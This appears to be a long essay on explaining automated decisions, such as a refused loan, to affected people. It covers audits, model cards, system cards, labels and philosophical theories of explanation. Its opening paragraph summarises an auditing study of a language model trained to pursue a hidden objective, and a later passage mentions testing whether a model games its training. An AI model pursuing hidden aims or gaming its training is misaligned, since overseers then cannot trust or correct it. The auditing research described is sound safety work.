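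Downloaded weights remove the limit on queries and let the auditor look inside the model. This matters most for faults that nobody would think to test for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only query access, failed. Because the successful teams also had the training data, the experiment does not show how much the weights alone contributed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons help auditors discover hidden behaviours, which suggests that the weights contribute something.

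The table compares what each kind of access would let an auditor find out about the lender.

| Question | Weights | Queries to the running system | Documents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What income would have been enough? | Yes, with the pass mark and the preprocessing code | Yes | Only if the lender states the rule |
| Does the model react to something nobody thought to test? | Sometimes | Only by luck | No |
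| Does "income" mean take-home pay? | No | Often, by comparing results with the published formula | Yes, if they are accurate |
| Is somebody else's debt in the applicant's file? | No | No | Only if they include the file |

Queries can expose a mistake in data preparation that an auditor with only the weights would miss, so more technical access is not always better.

### Trusting the people who checked

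Most applicants would not read an auditor's report either, so their trust in the lender would have to depend on their trust in the auditor. This kind of trust is common. Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues point out in *Social Explainability of AI* that most passengers board planes with little idea of how they work, because they trust the institutions that oversee aviation.

Kroeger and colleagues tested whether information about oversight could also build trust in AI. They showed 350 people in the UK online advertisements with different explanations of why the system had chosen those advertisements. Technical explanations listed percentages for factors such as search history and time of day. "Social" explanations mentioned assurances such as certification by the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, or a promise not to pass on data. Some also included a sentence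 about the person's searches.

Participants then rated their trust from 0 to 5. Technical explanations produced the lowest trust among people who rated their digital skills lowest, and the highest among those who rated them excellent. Adding the sentence about searches to a social explanation increased trust. The differences were fairly small, and the average rating was only 2.32.

These results measure trust but provide little evidence about whether it was warranted. The researchers had not tailored the advertisements to the participants, so the ratings could not reflect how well a real system worked. They also found no significant difference between citing the regulator and only promising to respect privacy. If people respond equally to both, their trust does not depend on whether anyone has checked. Kroeger and colleagues warn that explanations can lead people to trust a system they would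 not trust if they fully understood it.

Airline passengers have better grounds for trust than people affected by AI decisions. Regulators inspect planes and can ground them, and everybody notices a crash. When a lender wrongly refuses a loan, the refusal looks like any other, so mistakes may continue for years without an investigation. Houston's teachers might reasonably have assumed that the district had checked their scores, but the district relied on SAS and did no checking of its own.

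In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that a flood of information does little for trust unless its audience can sort and assess it. Few loan applicants can assess a set of weights. They could assess an auditor's certificate somewhat better if it listed who paid for the audit, what the auditor saw, and what would have made the lender fail. If a regulator states only that it has certified a system, applicants have almost nothing to assess.

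### From an audit to one refusal

Publishing a model lets anyone audit it but doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so. Idaho had used automated budgets for several years before anyone sued. Eppink called it a "lucky coincidence" that the participants found a lawyer who had time for the case and was naive enough to demand to know the method. Lawsuits like these also attract attention because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how often competent critics examine flawed systems. Having many readers isn't enough either, since many people who read X's released code misread the formula.

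Experts who examine a system may disagree. Idaho's analyst argued that the 733 usable records were still a statistically adequate sample, and the court replied that so many known errors suggested many unknown ones. The two sides' experts also disagreed about how to repair the tool, and the judge told the parties to work out a plan together instead of choosing between them. Such disagreement limits the value of expert review less than it may seem, because nobody needed to settle every technical dispute to see that the tool was unreliable. But a participant without an expert would have had no way of judging the remaining disputes.

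An audit of a whole system also doesn't show which individual decisions were wrong. Idaho's programme had about 3,600 participants, so if the tool failed 15% of them, about 540 people had inadequate budgets. A participant could read the whole ruling and still not know whether she was one of them. To find out, somebody would have to compare her scores with what she can and cannot do. The court ordered helpers and scoring booklets for this kind of work. A helper for the loan applicant would start with the credit file, and could find somebody else's debt in it even if the lender never released its model.

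## What lay readers learn from model cards and labels

An applicant needs an expert to interpret a model's weights, but might be able to read a model card alone. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a card of one or two pages with each model. They were worried that an overall score can hide failures. Commercial face recognition systems, for example, made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and this was discovered only after the systems were in use. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked developers to report test results separately by age, sex, skin type and other relevant characteristics, and for combinations of these.

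A model card has nine sections. The first three cover basic details of the model, its intended uses, and factors that might affect how well it works, such as people's age or the lighting in a photograph. The next four cover performance measures, test data, training data and results, and the last two cover ethical considerations and any remaining warnings. The section on performance measures has an entry for decision thresholds. A lender that filled it in would publish its cutoff for approving loans, which releases of weights usually omit.

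Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader for model cards, including developers, policymakers and organisations thinking of adopting a model. The last are "impacted individuals", who could use a card to understand how a model works or to "pursue remedies". *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

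The section on intended use might still help an affected person to complain. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a tool that scores how toxic online comments are, and they state in it that the tool is not meant for fully automated moderation or for judging specific individuals. If a website banned somebody based on the score alone, that person could point out that the tool's developers had advised against this. A refused loan applicant could make a similar complaint if the lender had bought a model designed for another purpose.

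### System cards

Google says on its *Model Cards* site that its early cards were adequate for models such as a face detector, and that it has since adapted them for generative AI. Developers of the largest language models now publish much longer system cards, which cover both the model and the safeguards around it.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documentation of five leading models in late 2025. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 reported the most extensive safety tests, including attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave and assessments of whether it could help with biological or computer attacks. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 also covered how the model behaves when it acts on its own, whether it games its training, and its possible welfare.

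Model cards and labels describe what a model might do, whoever uses it. Suppose a lender uses GPT-5 to assess loan applications. A rejected applicant could read the whole system card without finding the lender's pass mark or its instructions to the model. OpenAI could not have included them, because the lender chose them later.

Mamirov and colleagues also score documentation out of 100. They give 25 points for safety evaluations, including 3 for tests of fairness and bias, and another 20 for critical risks such as help with weapons. No points depend on whether affected people can find out how to question a decision. This is a sensible way to score documents meant for regulators, but a developer could get full marks for a document that is no use to the applicant.

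### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Like published weights, a model card describes the model but does not explain the particular decision a loan applicant wants to understand. A lender may have honestly measured its model's accuracy at 92% and still have refused this applicant because of somebody else's debt.

Some readers could get more from the card than the accuracy figure. Suppose the lender tested its model on 1,000 applicants, with these results:

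| | Lender approves | Lender refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 752 | 48 | 800 |
| Would not repay | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 782 | 218 | 1,000 |

The lender makes the right decision for 752 + 170 = 922 people, so the accuracy on its card is 92%. Of the 218 people it refused, 48 would have repaid, so 22% of refusals are wrong. A refused applicant might wrongly conclude from the card that there is an 8% chance the refusal was a mistake. The 8% is the error rate for all applicants, most of whom the lender approved.

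A reader can't work out what share of refusals are wrong from the accuracy alone. The model makes 78 mistakes, and its accuracy is 92% whether those are bad loans or wrong refusals. If all 78 were bad loans, no refusal would be wrong. If all 78 were wrong refusals, the lender would refuse 278 people, and 28% of the refusals would be wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers list four error rates. The applicant needs the one that gives the share of refusals that are wrong. This is called the false discovery rate if the developer counts a refusal as "positive", and the false omission rate if the developer counts an approval as "positive". A reader who doesn't know which convention the developer used may pick the wrong number.

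If the card lacks this rate, a reader can calculate it from three others: the share of applicants who would repay (80%), the share of those applicants the lender refuses (48 of 800, or 6%), and the share of non-repayers it refuses (170 of 200, or 85%).

```
wrong refusals = 0.80 × 0.06 = 0.048
right refusals = 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.170
share of refusals that are wrong = 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.170) = 0.22
```

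The share of applicants who would repay is easy to overlook, but it has a large effect on how often refusals are wrong. If 900 in 1,000 would repay and the other two rates stayed the same, the lender would wrongly refuse 54 people and rightly refuse 85, so 39% of its refusals would be wrong. A developer who tested the model on riskier people than the lender's real applicants would therefore make refusals look more reliable than they are.

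Few applicants will do this sum, so the lender should do it for them. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people who struggle with numbers understand risks better as counts, such as "3 out of 10", than as percentages. It also cites an experiment in which lay readers understood tables like the one above better once researchers had put the terms in context and used a flow chart to show the reading order. The lender can write "Of 218 people we refused, 48 would have repaid" without using any technical terms.

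A real lender would have trouble counting the 48, because people refused a loan get no chance to repay it. It would have to estimate the number, for instance from the records of similar people it approved, so the figure that matters most to refused applicants is one of the least certain on the card.

Even a perfectly accurate figure would be an average over all 218 refusals. The applicant scored -0.2, just under the pass mark of 0, where mistakes are probably more common than among people with very low scores. If 80 people scored between -0.3 and 0, and 30 of them would have repaid, 38% of the refusals in that group would be wrong. The lender could put this on the card too, but all 80 people would read the same number and, as with the Idaho ruling, none of them could tell from it whether they were among the 30.

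The card also counts a denial as "wrong" only if the applicant would have repaid the loan. An applicant whose file contains a stranger's debt has good reason to complain either way.

Jane, who suspected that her bank had held her age against her, could learn more from a card. In the other sample card by Mitchell and colleagues, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, the false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups. Suppose the bank's card showed that 22% of refusals were wrong overall, but 35% among people over 65. Jane still would not know whether her own refusal was wrong, but she could show those figures to a lawyer or regulator.

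### What developers put in their cards

All this depends on developers filling in the relevant sections. Most public model cards are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It hosted more than 2.6 million models in February 2026. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 cards from the site and found that developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

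Mamirov and colleagues looked at 100 Hugging Face cards in 2025. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially, and a similar share covered uses to avoid. Only about 20% had anything on interpretability. Metrics were much more common than one would expect from the 2024 analysis, but this is weak evidence of progress because the second sample was far smaller and the two teams used different methods.

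The 100 cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use the model. An applicant comparing two lenders' cards might have to look for the same fact under different headings.

Careful developers also leave gaps in their model cards. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared ten cards with published guidelines on AI ethics. Five were cards that earlier researchers had praised, and five were for models trending on Hugging Face. All ten explained the quality of the data, the training or the results, but only six assessed the risks of using the model. Overall, the developers emphasised capability and reliability and neglected explainability, fairness and user autonomy.

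Developers who want an audience have little reason to write model cards for lay readers. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular 10% of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the least popular 80%. The popular models had longer cards, with more code examples and more links to software and research papers. The cards may not have caused the popularity, since a large company can both write more and attract more attention. But downloads and likes come mainly from people who want to build something with a model, and sample code is useful to them. Loan applicants don't download models, so a card that served them well would not make its model more popular.

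Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and suggested using cards alongside outside audits.

### Whether readers understand the cards

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) first showed several kinds of card to ten specialists in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. All ten doubted that an analyst without expert training would understand a standard card or know how to act on it. Three said even students of the subject have trouble with terms such as "precision" and "recall".

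The researchers then interviewed 20 such analysts, who used machine learning models in their work but had no formal training in the field. The analysts read the standard card for a model that judges whether text is positive or negative in tone. Almost half could not correctly say what the model did. Four thought it sorted text into categories of some kind, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were not confident in their answers.

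The task was harder than it might have been because the model was a modified version of another one and the information was spread over two cards. A loan model's card would also cover a more familiar subject. But these readers worked with such models, so they started with more knowledge than most loan applicants would have, and they still got wrong the most basic question a reader could ask.

The analysts also saw an interactive card with a plain summary, warnings and explanations of the charts. Readers could type in a sentence of their own, see how the model classified it and say whether they agreed. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand than the standard card. This is evidence that they felt they understood it better. The design of the comparison also favoured the interactive card, because everybody had already studied the standard one and the researchers demonstrated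 the new one before handing it over.

If the lender's card included an interactive form where applicants could enter their details and try different incomes, the applicant could find out that 36,000 would have been enough, which plainer wording alone could not show. The card would then give information about one case as well as about the model. The applicant would still depend on the lender to connect the form to the system it actually uses.

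Neither version did much to help the analysts think about ethics. Only four said the examples on sensitive subjects could stimulate discussion. One agreed that a list of unintended uses was important but asked how anyone would know what was unintended.

Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues (2023) had better results with a standard card. In *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card*, they gave non-experts either the full card of an existing AI or a shorter version, and asked them questions about the AI. Readers of the full card could answer the questions, but they were less confident in their answers and found the card less understandable than readers of the shorter versions did.

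Both studies tested comprehension, and their results seem to disagree, perhaps because their tasks differed in difficulty. Crisan and colleagues asked people to say, unprompted, what a model does, which is harder than looking up the answer to a specific question. A refused applicant's task falls somewhere between the two, because the applicant has a specific question but the card was not written to answer it.

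Bracamonte and colleagues also found that a short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Perhaps readers suspected that the developer had left out details to hide something. If so, a lender could make itself look more trustworthy by adding detail, even if few applicants understood it.

### Shorter cards for the public

In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024) rewrote a model's technical description in plain language for people outside the field. They considered the result too thin for AI researchers but good enough for policy readers to ask follow-up questions. But they argue that leaving out safety details can harm policy readers more than the developers who usually read model cards.

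Bogucka and colleagues designed a one-page card that describes the benefits and risks of a particular use of AI, what the operator does about the risks, and the data and models involved. They tested it online with 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public chosen to match the population by age, sex and race.

The participants considered two systems that a supermarket might install, a checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. They got the card for one system and a full report with much the same content for the other. Members of the public then wrote an email to the supermarket, either thanking it for the system or asking it to remove the system, and gave their reasons. Two of the researchers marked the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each writer had used.

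The results for the public were:

| | Card | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark for the email (out of 5) | 2.92 | 1.91 |
| Average time to read and write | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Usability rating (out of 100) | 63 | 49 |
| Preferred by | 70% | 30% |

Developers and compliance experts also wrote better emails with the card, by 1.3 to 1.4 points, so the report was difficult even for people used to such documents.

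The marks are more informative than a preference would be, because participants had to use what they had read, but they don't directly test comprehension. To earn full marks, an email had to be specific to the system, make a clear recommendation and give varied arguments about matters such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card has sections on these same subjects, so a participant could probably do well by repeating a point from each. Some participants were also unsure what they were looking at. One member of the public complained that nothing explained what a filled-in box meant in the grids showing who faces each risk.

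Still, writing to a system's operator to object to the system is close to what an affected person may need to do, and few studies of documentation ask participants to do this. The card also lists the operator's registered office and an email address or telephone number for reporting problems. A refused applicant might find these contact details more useful than any information about the model.

### Labels

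Some designers have reduced the information further, to a label. Before designing their card, Bogucka and colleagues held focus groups with 12 people, four from outside the field. They showed the groups two AI labels, one modelled on food packaging and the other on the energy ratings of household appliances, and asked what such a label should contain.

Participants wanted a label they could take in at a glance. A developer suggested a star rating for safety, and a lay participant wanted to see immediately how safe a product was and who had certified it. Participants imagined using a label to compare services before buying one and to find out whom to contact if something went wrong. The groups were small and discussed only what people would like, so they don't show what anyone would learn from a label.

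Energy labels work partly because everyone who buys a fridge wants it to use less electricity and can choose another. A loan applicant can choose another lender, but not the model a lender uses. A single grade for that model would also have to weigh wrong refusals against bad loans, and the applicant and the lender would weigh them differently. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about surveillance, where the people running a system may care most about catching everyone they are looking for, while the people being watched care most about false alarms.

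The finished card has a label of this kind in one corner, showing the system's risk level under the EU's AI Act. The face-recognition checkout counts as high risk and the number plate reader as limited risk. The level depends on what a system is for, so two supermarkets with face-recognition checkouts would both get "high", even if one misidentified ten times as many customers. The colours may not help either, because high risk is dark orange and limited risk is yellow, and the researchers themselves cite evidence that people have trouble telling whether orange or yellow signals greater danger.

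A label can benefit people who never read it. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from other markets. When the authorities made restaurants' hygiene grades easy to see, restaurants improved their practices. A lender that had to publish its share of wrong refusals might similarly try to reduce it. But published ratings in healthcare also led providers to be more selective about which patients they took, and a lender could improve its figure by discouraging people with difficult cases from applying.

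### Choosing among labelled systems

Erlei and colleagues also tested whether people make better choices when they know more about AI systems. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for every correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

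One group of participants saw only the systems' names. A second group also saw each system's accuracy in tests. All the good systems had high accuracy, but so did a third of the bad ones, as can happen when a model does well on its test data but fails on new cases. A third group also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which was enough to tell good systems from bad with certainty.

People who saw the accuracy figures handed over about as many decisions as those who saw only names, but they chose bad systems less often. When three of the ten systems were bad, they earned about 36 more coins in every ten rounds, or a little over one extra correct answer. The gain was 24 coins with six bad systems and 8 coins with nine, though the gain with nine could have been due to chance.

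The accuracy figure was less useful in markets with more bad systems because high accuracy was a weaker sign that a system was good. When three of the ten systems were bad, eight had high accuracy, and seven of those eight were good. When nine were bad, four had high accuracy, and only one of those four was good. As with the 22% in the loan example, the figure's meaning depended on a background rate that participants were not told.

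Erlei and colleagues tested full information only in the market with nine bad systems. Participants almost always avoided the bad systems, but they handed over only 58% of their decisions to AI. They lost an average of 147 coins by making the rest themselves. The researchers suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI.

This experiment is better evidence of a label's usefulness than a survey of preferences because it measured what people did with information when money was at stake. But participants did not need to understand how any system worked. And in the loan task, they played the lender, approving or refusing a loan after seeing eleven facts about the applicant. An accuracy label helped them choose a tool for judging the applicant, who neither saw the label nor chose the tool.

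### Readers who have been refused something

None of these studies set out to recruit people whom an AI system had refused something. Crisan and colleagues turned away 89 of the 176 people who answered their advertisement because they had never used machine learning or language models. That was reasonable in a study of analysts, but our applicant, who only filled in a form, would have been turned away too. The members of the public in the study by Bogucka and colleagues were in the position of affected people, as customers of the supermarket. But they were judging a proposal, so the cameras had not yet misidentified any of them.

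It is hard to say how people refused a loan would differ from paid study participants. They have a reason to read closely, and might understand more than a participant who wants to finish. They might also distrust anything the lender wrote, or be too upset to work through a table of error rates. Most importantly, they would be reading the card to answer a question about their own case.

Researchers could easily run a test in which they give refused applicants the lender's card and ask why the lender refused them. The card does not contain the reason, so the test would show how many people wrongly thought they had found one. Bogucka and colleagues have already drawn up a card for a system that helps allocate housing benefit, where a refused applicant could lose their home. They made it to show that their design could be adapted, and tested only the two supermarket cards.

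## What makes a statement an explanation to someone

Suppose the lender goes beyond a model card and gives the applicant a complete and accurate record of the case, including the data, the weights, every step of the calculation and the pass mark. Many philosophers and psychologists would say that the lender still hasn't explained the refusal, because explaining is something one person does for another.

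Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this view to AI researchers. Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications and complained that developers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller argued that the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what helps a lay person.

The argument against the complete record has four premises and a conclusion:

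1. An explanation answers a question.
2. The question contains a contrast ("why this rather than that?"), and the person asking it already believes some things and lacks others.
3. To answer it, somebody has to select the facts that bear on the contrast and that this person lacks.
4. A complete record selects nothing for this person.
5. So a complete record is not yet an explanation.

Someone who accepts all this can still want the lender to release the record, for example so that an auditor can check it.

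### "Why did you refuse me?"

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that the same why-question can mean different things, depending on which alternatives the speaker has in mind. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why he ate the apple instead of another fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question. Speakers rarely spell out the alternatives, since the context usually makes them obvious.

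The applicant's question works in the same way. Under the original formula the applicant scored -0.2, with an income of 32,000 and one debt collection. The right answer depends on the approval that the applicant is comparing this with:

| Comparison | What differs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A brother with the same income, approved at 0.6 | He has no collections | The debt collection |
| A colleague with one collection, approved at 0.2 | She earns 40,000 | The applicant's income |
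| The applicant's own approval last year, on the same facts | The pass mark was -0.3 | The lender raised the pass mark |

All three answers are true, but the debt collection can't explain why the colleague did better, because she has one too. In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, Hilton (1991) describes how people generally treat what two cases share as background and call what differs "the" explanation. Hilton therefore thinks researchers should study an explanation together with the question it answers.

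The formula's weights cannot explain some differences in outcome, such as why a neighbour with exactly the same income and collections got a loan on the same day the applicant was refused. The applicant would need to ask about something else, such as whether an employee overrode the score.

Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question has a contrast. Miller cites two who think that curious people may want the whole chain of causes, with no comparison in mind. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) criticises the broader view that context determines both the contrast and which factors are relevant. These objections matter less here because refused applicants usually ask after hoping for approval, so they have at least one alternative in mind.

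Lenders need not always write their letters as comparisons. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, the source of Jane's story, compared six styles of explanation across several scenarios, including a refused loan. One style listed all the causes. Others compared the person with somebody who got the opposite result, with their own past, or with a hypothetical version of themselves. Lay participants did not generally prefer the comparisons or find them easier to understand. They rated explanations of imagined decisions, so their ratings are weak evidence about people who have been refused a loan themselves. Still, a comparison that the lender chooses may answer a question the reader never had.

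### Explaining as a speech act

The philosopher Peter Achinstein treats explaining as a speech act, like promising or warning. Gaszczyk (2023), in *Helping Others to Understand*, summarises this view as holding that explaining something means communicating it with the intention of making it understandable to an audience. By that standard, a log that the lender's software writes automatically is not an explanation, because nobody produced it to help this applicant understand. In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, Achinstein argued that van Fraassen's theory is not genuinely pragmatic, though van Fraassen presented it as pragmatic.

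Gaszczyk thinks an explanation is proper only if it puts the audience in a position to understand. If a lender sincerely tries to inform people but sends them an unreadable letter, it meets Achinstein's condition but not Gaszczyk's. On Gaszczyk's account, the letter is still an explanation, but a defective one.

The explainer doesn't have to believe the explanation. Gaszczyk imagines a teacher, Stella, who is a creationist but knows the theory of evolution well and teaches it accurately, so her students come to understand it. Similarly, a bank employee who thinks the scoring system is nonsense could still explain a refusal.

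Paul Grice, another philosopher, described what people expect of each other in a cooperative conversation. In Miller's summary, speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. Hilton applied these maxims to causal explanation. The lender's complete record is truthful but does not meet the other three maxims.

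The extra material wastes the reader's time and can also distort their judgment. Miller describes experiments by Tetlock and Boettger, who told participants that a student called David studied for either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about David, people made less extreme predictions in both cases. The effect disappeared in a follow-up where participants knew that the facts had been picked at random, which suggests that the earlier participants had assumed every fact was there for a reason. An applicant who gets forty facts about a credit file may likewise give too little weight to the one that mattered.

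Readers also draw conclusions that the writer hasn't stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes these "conversational implicatures" as conclusions a hearer can work out from how something was said. If the lender writes only "your file shows a debt collection", the applicant will assume that the collection led to the refusal. The real reason may have been the staff's rule against lending to anyone in the first year of a job. The letter would then be true but misleading, so a regulator can't vet such letters just by checking each sentence for accuracy.

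People are fairly good at adjusting their explanations to the listener. In another study that Miller reviews, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who already knew about George's character, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They tended to mention whatever they thought the listener didn't know. A lender writing a standard letter can't do this. One applicant may never have heard of the debt, while another may have paid it off last month and need to learn that the credit bureau hasn't updated its file. An employee on the phone could ask which is the case.

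### One file and three readers

Van Fraassen borrows an example about a fatal car crash from Norwood Russell Hanson. A physician gives the cause of death as a haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as faulty brakes, and a town planner as the tall shrubs at the corner. They could all be right, but van Fraassen says that in a sense their answers can't be combined. The planner takes the brakes as given and imagines the road without shrubs, while the carriage-builder does the reverse.

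Suppose the lender gives its file on the applicant to three people. The file contains the full calculation, the software, the weights of the current and previous models, and a note that the applicant disputes the debt.

The applicant asks why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and the answer is the debt collection. A data scientist at the bank asks why the new model refused somebody the old one would have approved. The answer is that retraining changed the weight for each collection from -0.5 to -0.8. With the old weight, the score would have been 0.1. A regulator asks why the lender counted a disputed debt when its own policy is to have an employee check such cases first. The answer is that the software deletes notes about disputes before it calculates the score.

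The applicant takes the weights as given and imagines different data, while the data scientist does the reverse. The file contains all three answers, but an answer meant for one of these readers would not satisfy the others.

This example also shows a weakness in the view that an explanation should answer the question someone asks. The applicant could probably do more with the regulator's answer than with their own, because it shows that the lender broke its own policy. But an applicant who doesn't know that the software deletes notes would never think to ask about it.

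### "The record contains every answer"

Supporters of disclosure may reply that a record with every answer in it is better than a letter with one. Van Fraassen rejected a broader version of this idea, in which an all-knowing being has the complete explanation of everything and humans grasp only parts of it. He thought such a being would have all the information needed to answer any particular question, but that the information would not by itself be an explanation, just as a person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else.

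The difference between a record and an explanation matters in practice because someone has to select the relevant causes from the record. Miller accepts that people can sometimes work out their own explanation from a chain of causes, but doubts that lay users could do so for most AI models. The applicant can do this with the three-number formula, and if they end up understanding the refusal, it hardly matters whether philosophers call the record an explanation. With a large network, selecting the causes is the hardest part of the work, and handing over the record leaves it to the applicant, who is least able to do it.

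### Who chooses the reasons

When someone has to select the facts, it will usually be the lender, which has its own interests. It can truthfully tell the applicant to earn 4,000 more, blame the debt collection, or admit that it raised the pass mark. A lender that wants few complaints will avoid the last. Miller acknowledges that an explainer may want trust while the listener wants understanding, and that a convincing but less likely explanation may then suit the explainer better than the true one.

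Releasing everything doesn't solve this, because sheer bulk can also hide what matters, as Ananny and Crawford warned. Letting applicants choose the comparison and ask follow-up questions helps more. Miller describes Douglas Walton's model of explanatory dialogue, in which the explainer finishes by testing whether the listener has understood. Lenders are unlikely to test their customers, but an applicant could test the lender the same way by asking, "So would you have approved me at 36,000?" A wrong or evasive answer would show that the first explanation left something out.

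Listeners guard against misleading accounts to some extent. In an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw, also reviewed by Miller, people heard an account of a car accident that contained false assumptions. They later remembered the assumptions as facts if the account came from a neutral bystander, but not if it came from the driver. Applicants who think of a computer as neutral may therefore be less careful with an automated explanation than with one from a loan officer, though the experiment did not test this.

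None of this protects an applicant who never asks about the pass mark because they don't know it changed. To protect that applicant, someone independent needs to compare the lender's letters with its records.

### Simplifications that are partly false

An account short enough for the applicant can leave out most of the model without misdescribing it. "We would have approved you without the collection account" omits the weights but is true. "We refuse everyone with a collection account" is just as short but false, and it could lead the applicant to give up when a higher income would have been enough.

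A harder case is when developers explain a complicated model with a simpler one that imitates it. Critics call these explanations rationalisations because the simpler model works differently inside. The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that scientists also learn from models that are false in known ways. Physicists, for instance, can treat gas molecules as having no size and still understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Gaszczyk similarly argues that experts can give children real understanding by simplifying a subject, even with statements the experts believe to be false.

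The small loan network from earlier shows when this defence works. It ignores income below 20,000, and above that adds 0.05 to the score for every extra thousand. Suppose the lender tells everyone that "each extra thousand of income adds 0.05". The applicant, who earns 32,000 and scores -0.2, correctly works out that 36,000 would be enough. Someone who earns 10,000, has one collection and scores -0.8 would conclude from the same sentence that 26,000 is enough, when they also need 36,000.

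*Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022), a paper on medical AI by Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson, holds that a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the right inferences for its purposes. The lender's sentence meets this standard for the first person but not the second. Fleisher's comparison with science is also limited, because physicists know roughly when their simplified gas stops behaving like a real one, while an applicant can't tell when the lender's simplification stops being accurate. The lender would have to check that it is accurate for each person before sending it.

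An explanation that selects facts can still be too short. In a study that Miller reports, Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in how correct and complete they were. Participants understood the system most accurately when the explanations were both correct and complete, although these took more effort. They liked correct but incomplete explanations least, and asked for more clarification when given them. Someone refused a single loan has less reason to learn how the system works than someone who uses a music service every day, but a lender that gives one reason without detail should still expect people to ask for more.

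### Reasons without content

Very poor explanations can satisfy people, so satisfying the audience is not a sufficient test of an explanation. In a 1978 study, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a photocopier to let someone else go first. Some requests included a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), some included an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), and some included none. When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when given the real reason and 93% when given the empty one.

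Malin Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, and received real explanations, empty explanations or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

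Langer also found, in a result that gets less attention, that when the favour was large, the empty reason worked no better than giving none (24% agreed in both cases), while the real reason raised agreement to 42%. People seem to examine a reason more closely when more is at stake. Refused applicants have more to lose than a place in a queue, so there is some hope that they would do the same, though they are reacting to a decision rather than granting a favour.

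A lender's version of the empty reason would be "we refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria". This sounds like an explanation but only repeats the refusal. Even if it calmed every applicant, none would learn anything new about their case. A proper explanation may also fail to produce trust. In *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023), an experiment with 380 people, explanations designed to meet Miller's criteria left trust unchanged. So an applicant's satisfaction or dissatisfaction is poor evidence of whether they received an explanation.

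In 1987, the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a related objection to van Fraassen, that if the questioner's interests decide what is relevant, almost anything can explain almost anything. An applicant who believes in astrology might be content to hear that the planets were badly placed. Van Fraassen had written that context may choose only among factors that science already counts as relevant. Whether or not this fully answers Kitcher and Salmon, it suggests a sensible rule for lenders explaining a decision, that they may select only from the factors that produced it.

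The communicative account therefore needs two additions before it can serve as a standard for lenders. First, the explanation and whatever the applicant will naturally infer from it must be true of the model, and any simplification must hold for that applicant's case. Second, the explanation must be relevant to what the applicant can do, such as correct the file, dispute the decision, apply again or go to another lender. The lender may have to mention something the applicant did not know to ask about.

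If a lender tells a refused loan applicant, "Your score was -0.2 and the pass mark is 0," the statement is true, but the applicant can do nothing with it. "You would have qualified with an income of 33,000" would give the applicant something to aim for, but at that income the score would still be -0.15, so the statement is false. The lender could instead write, "We refused your application because of an unpaid phone bill that a credit bureau reported in March. Without it, we would have approved the loan." An applicant who never had a contract with that phone company would then know what to dispute.

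## Explanations of single decisions and how people misread them

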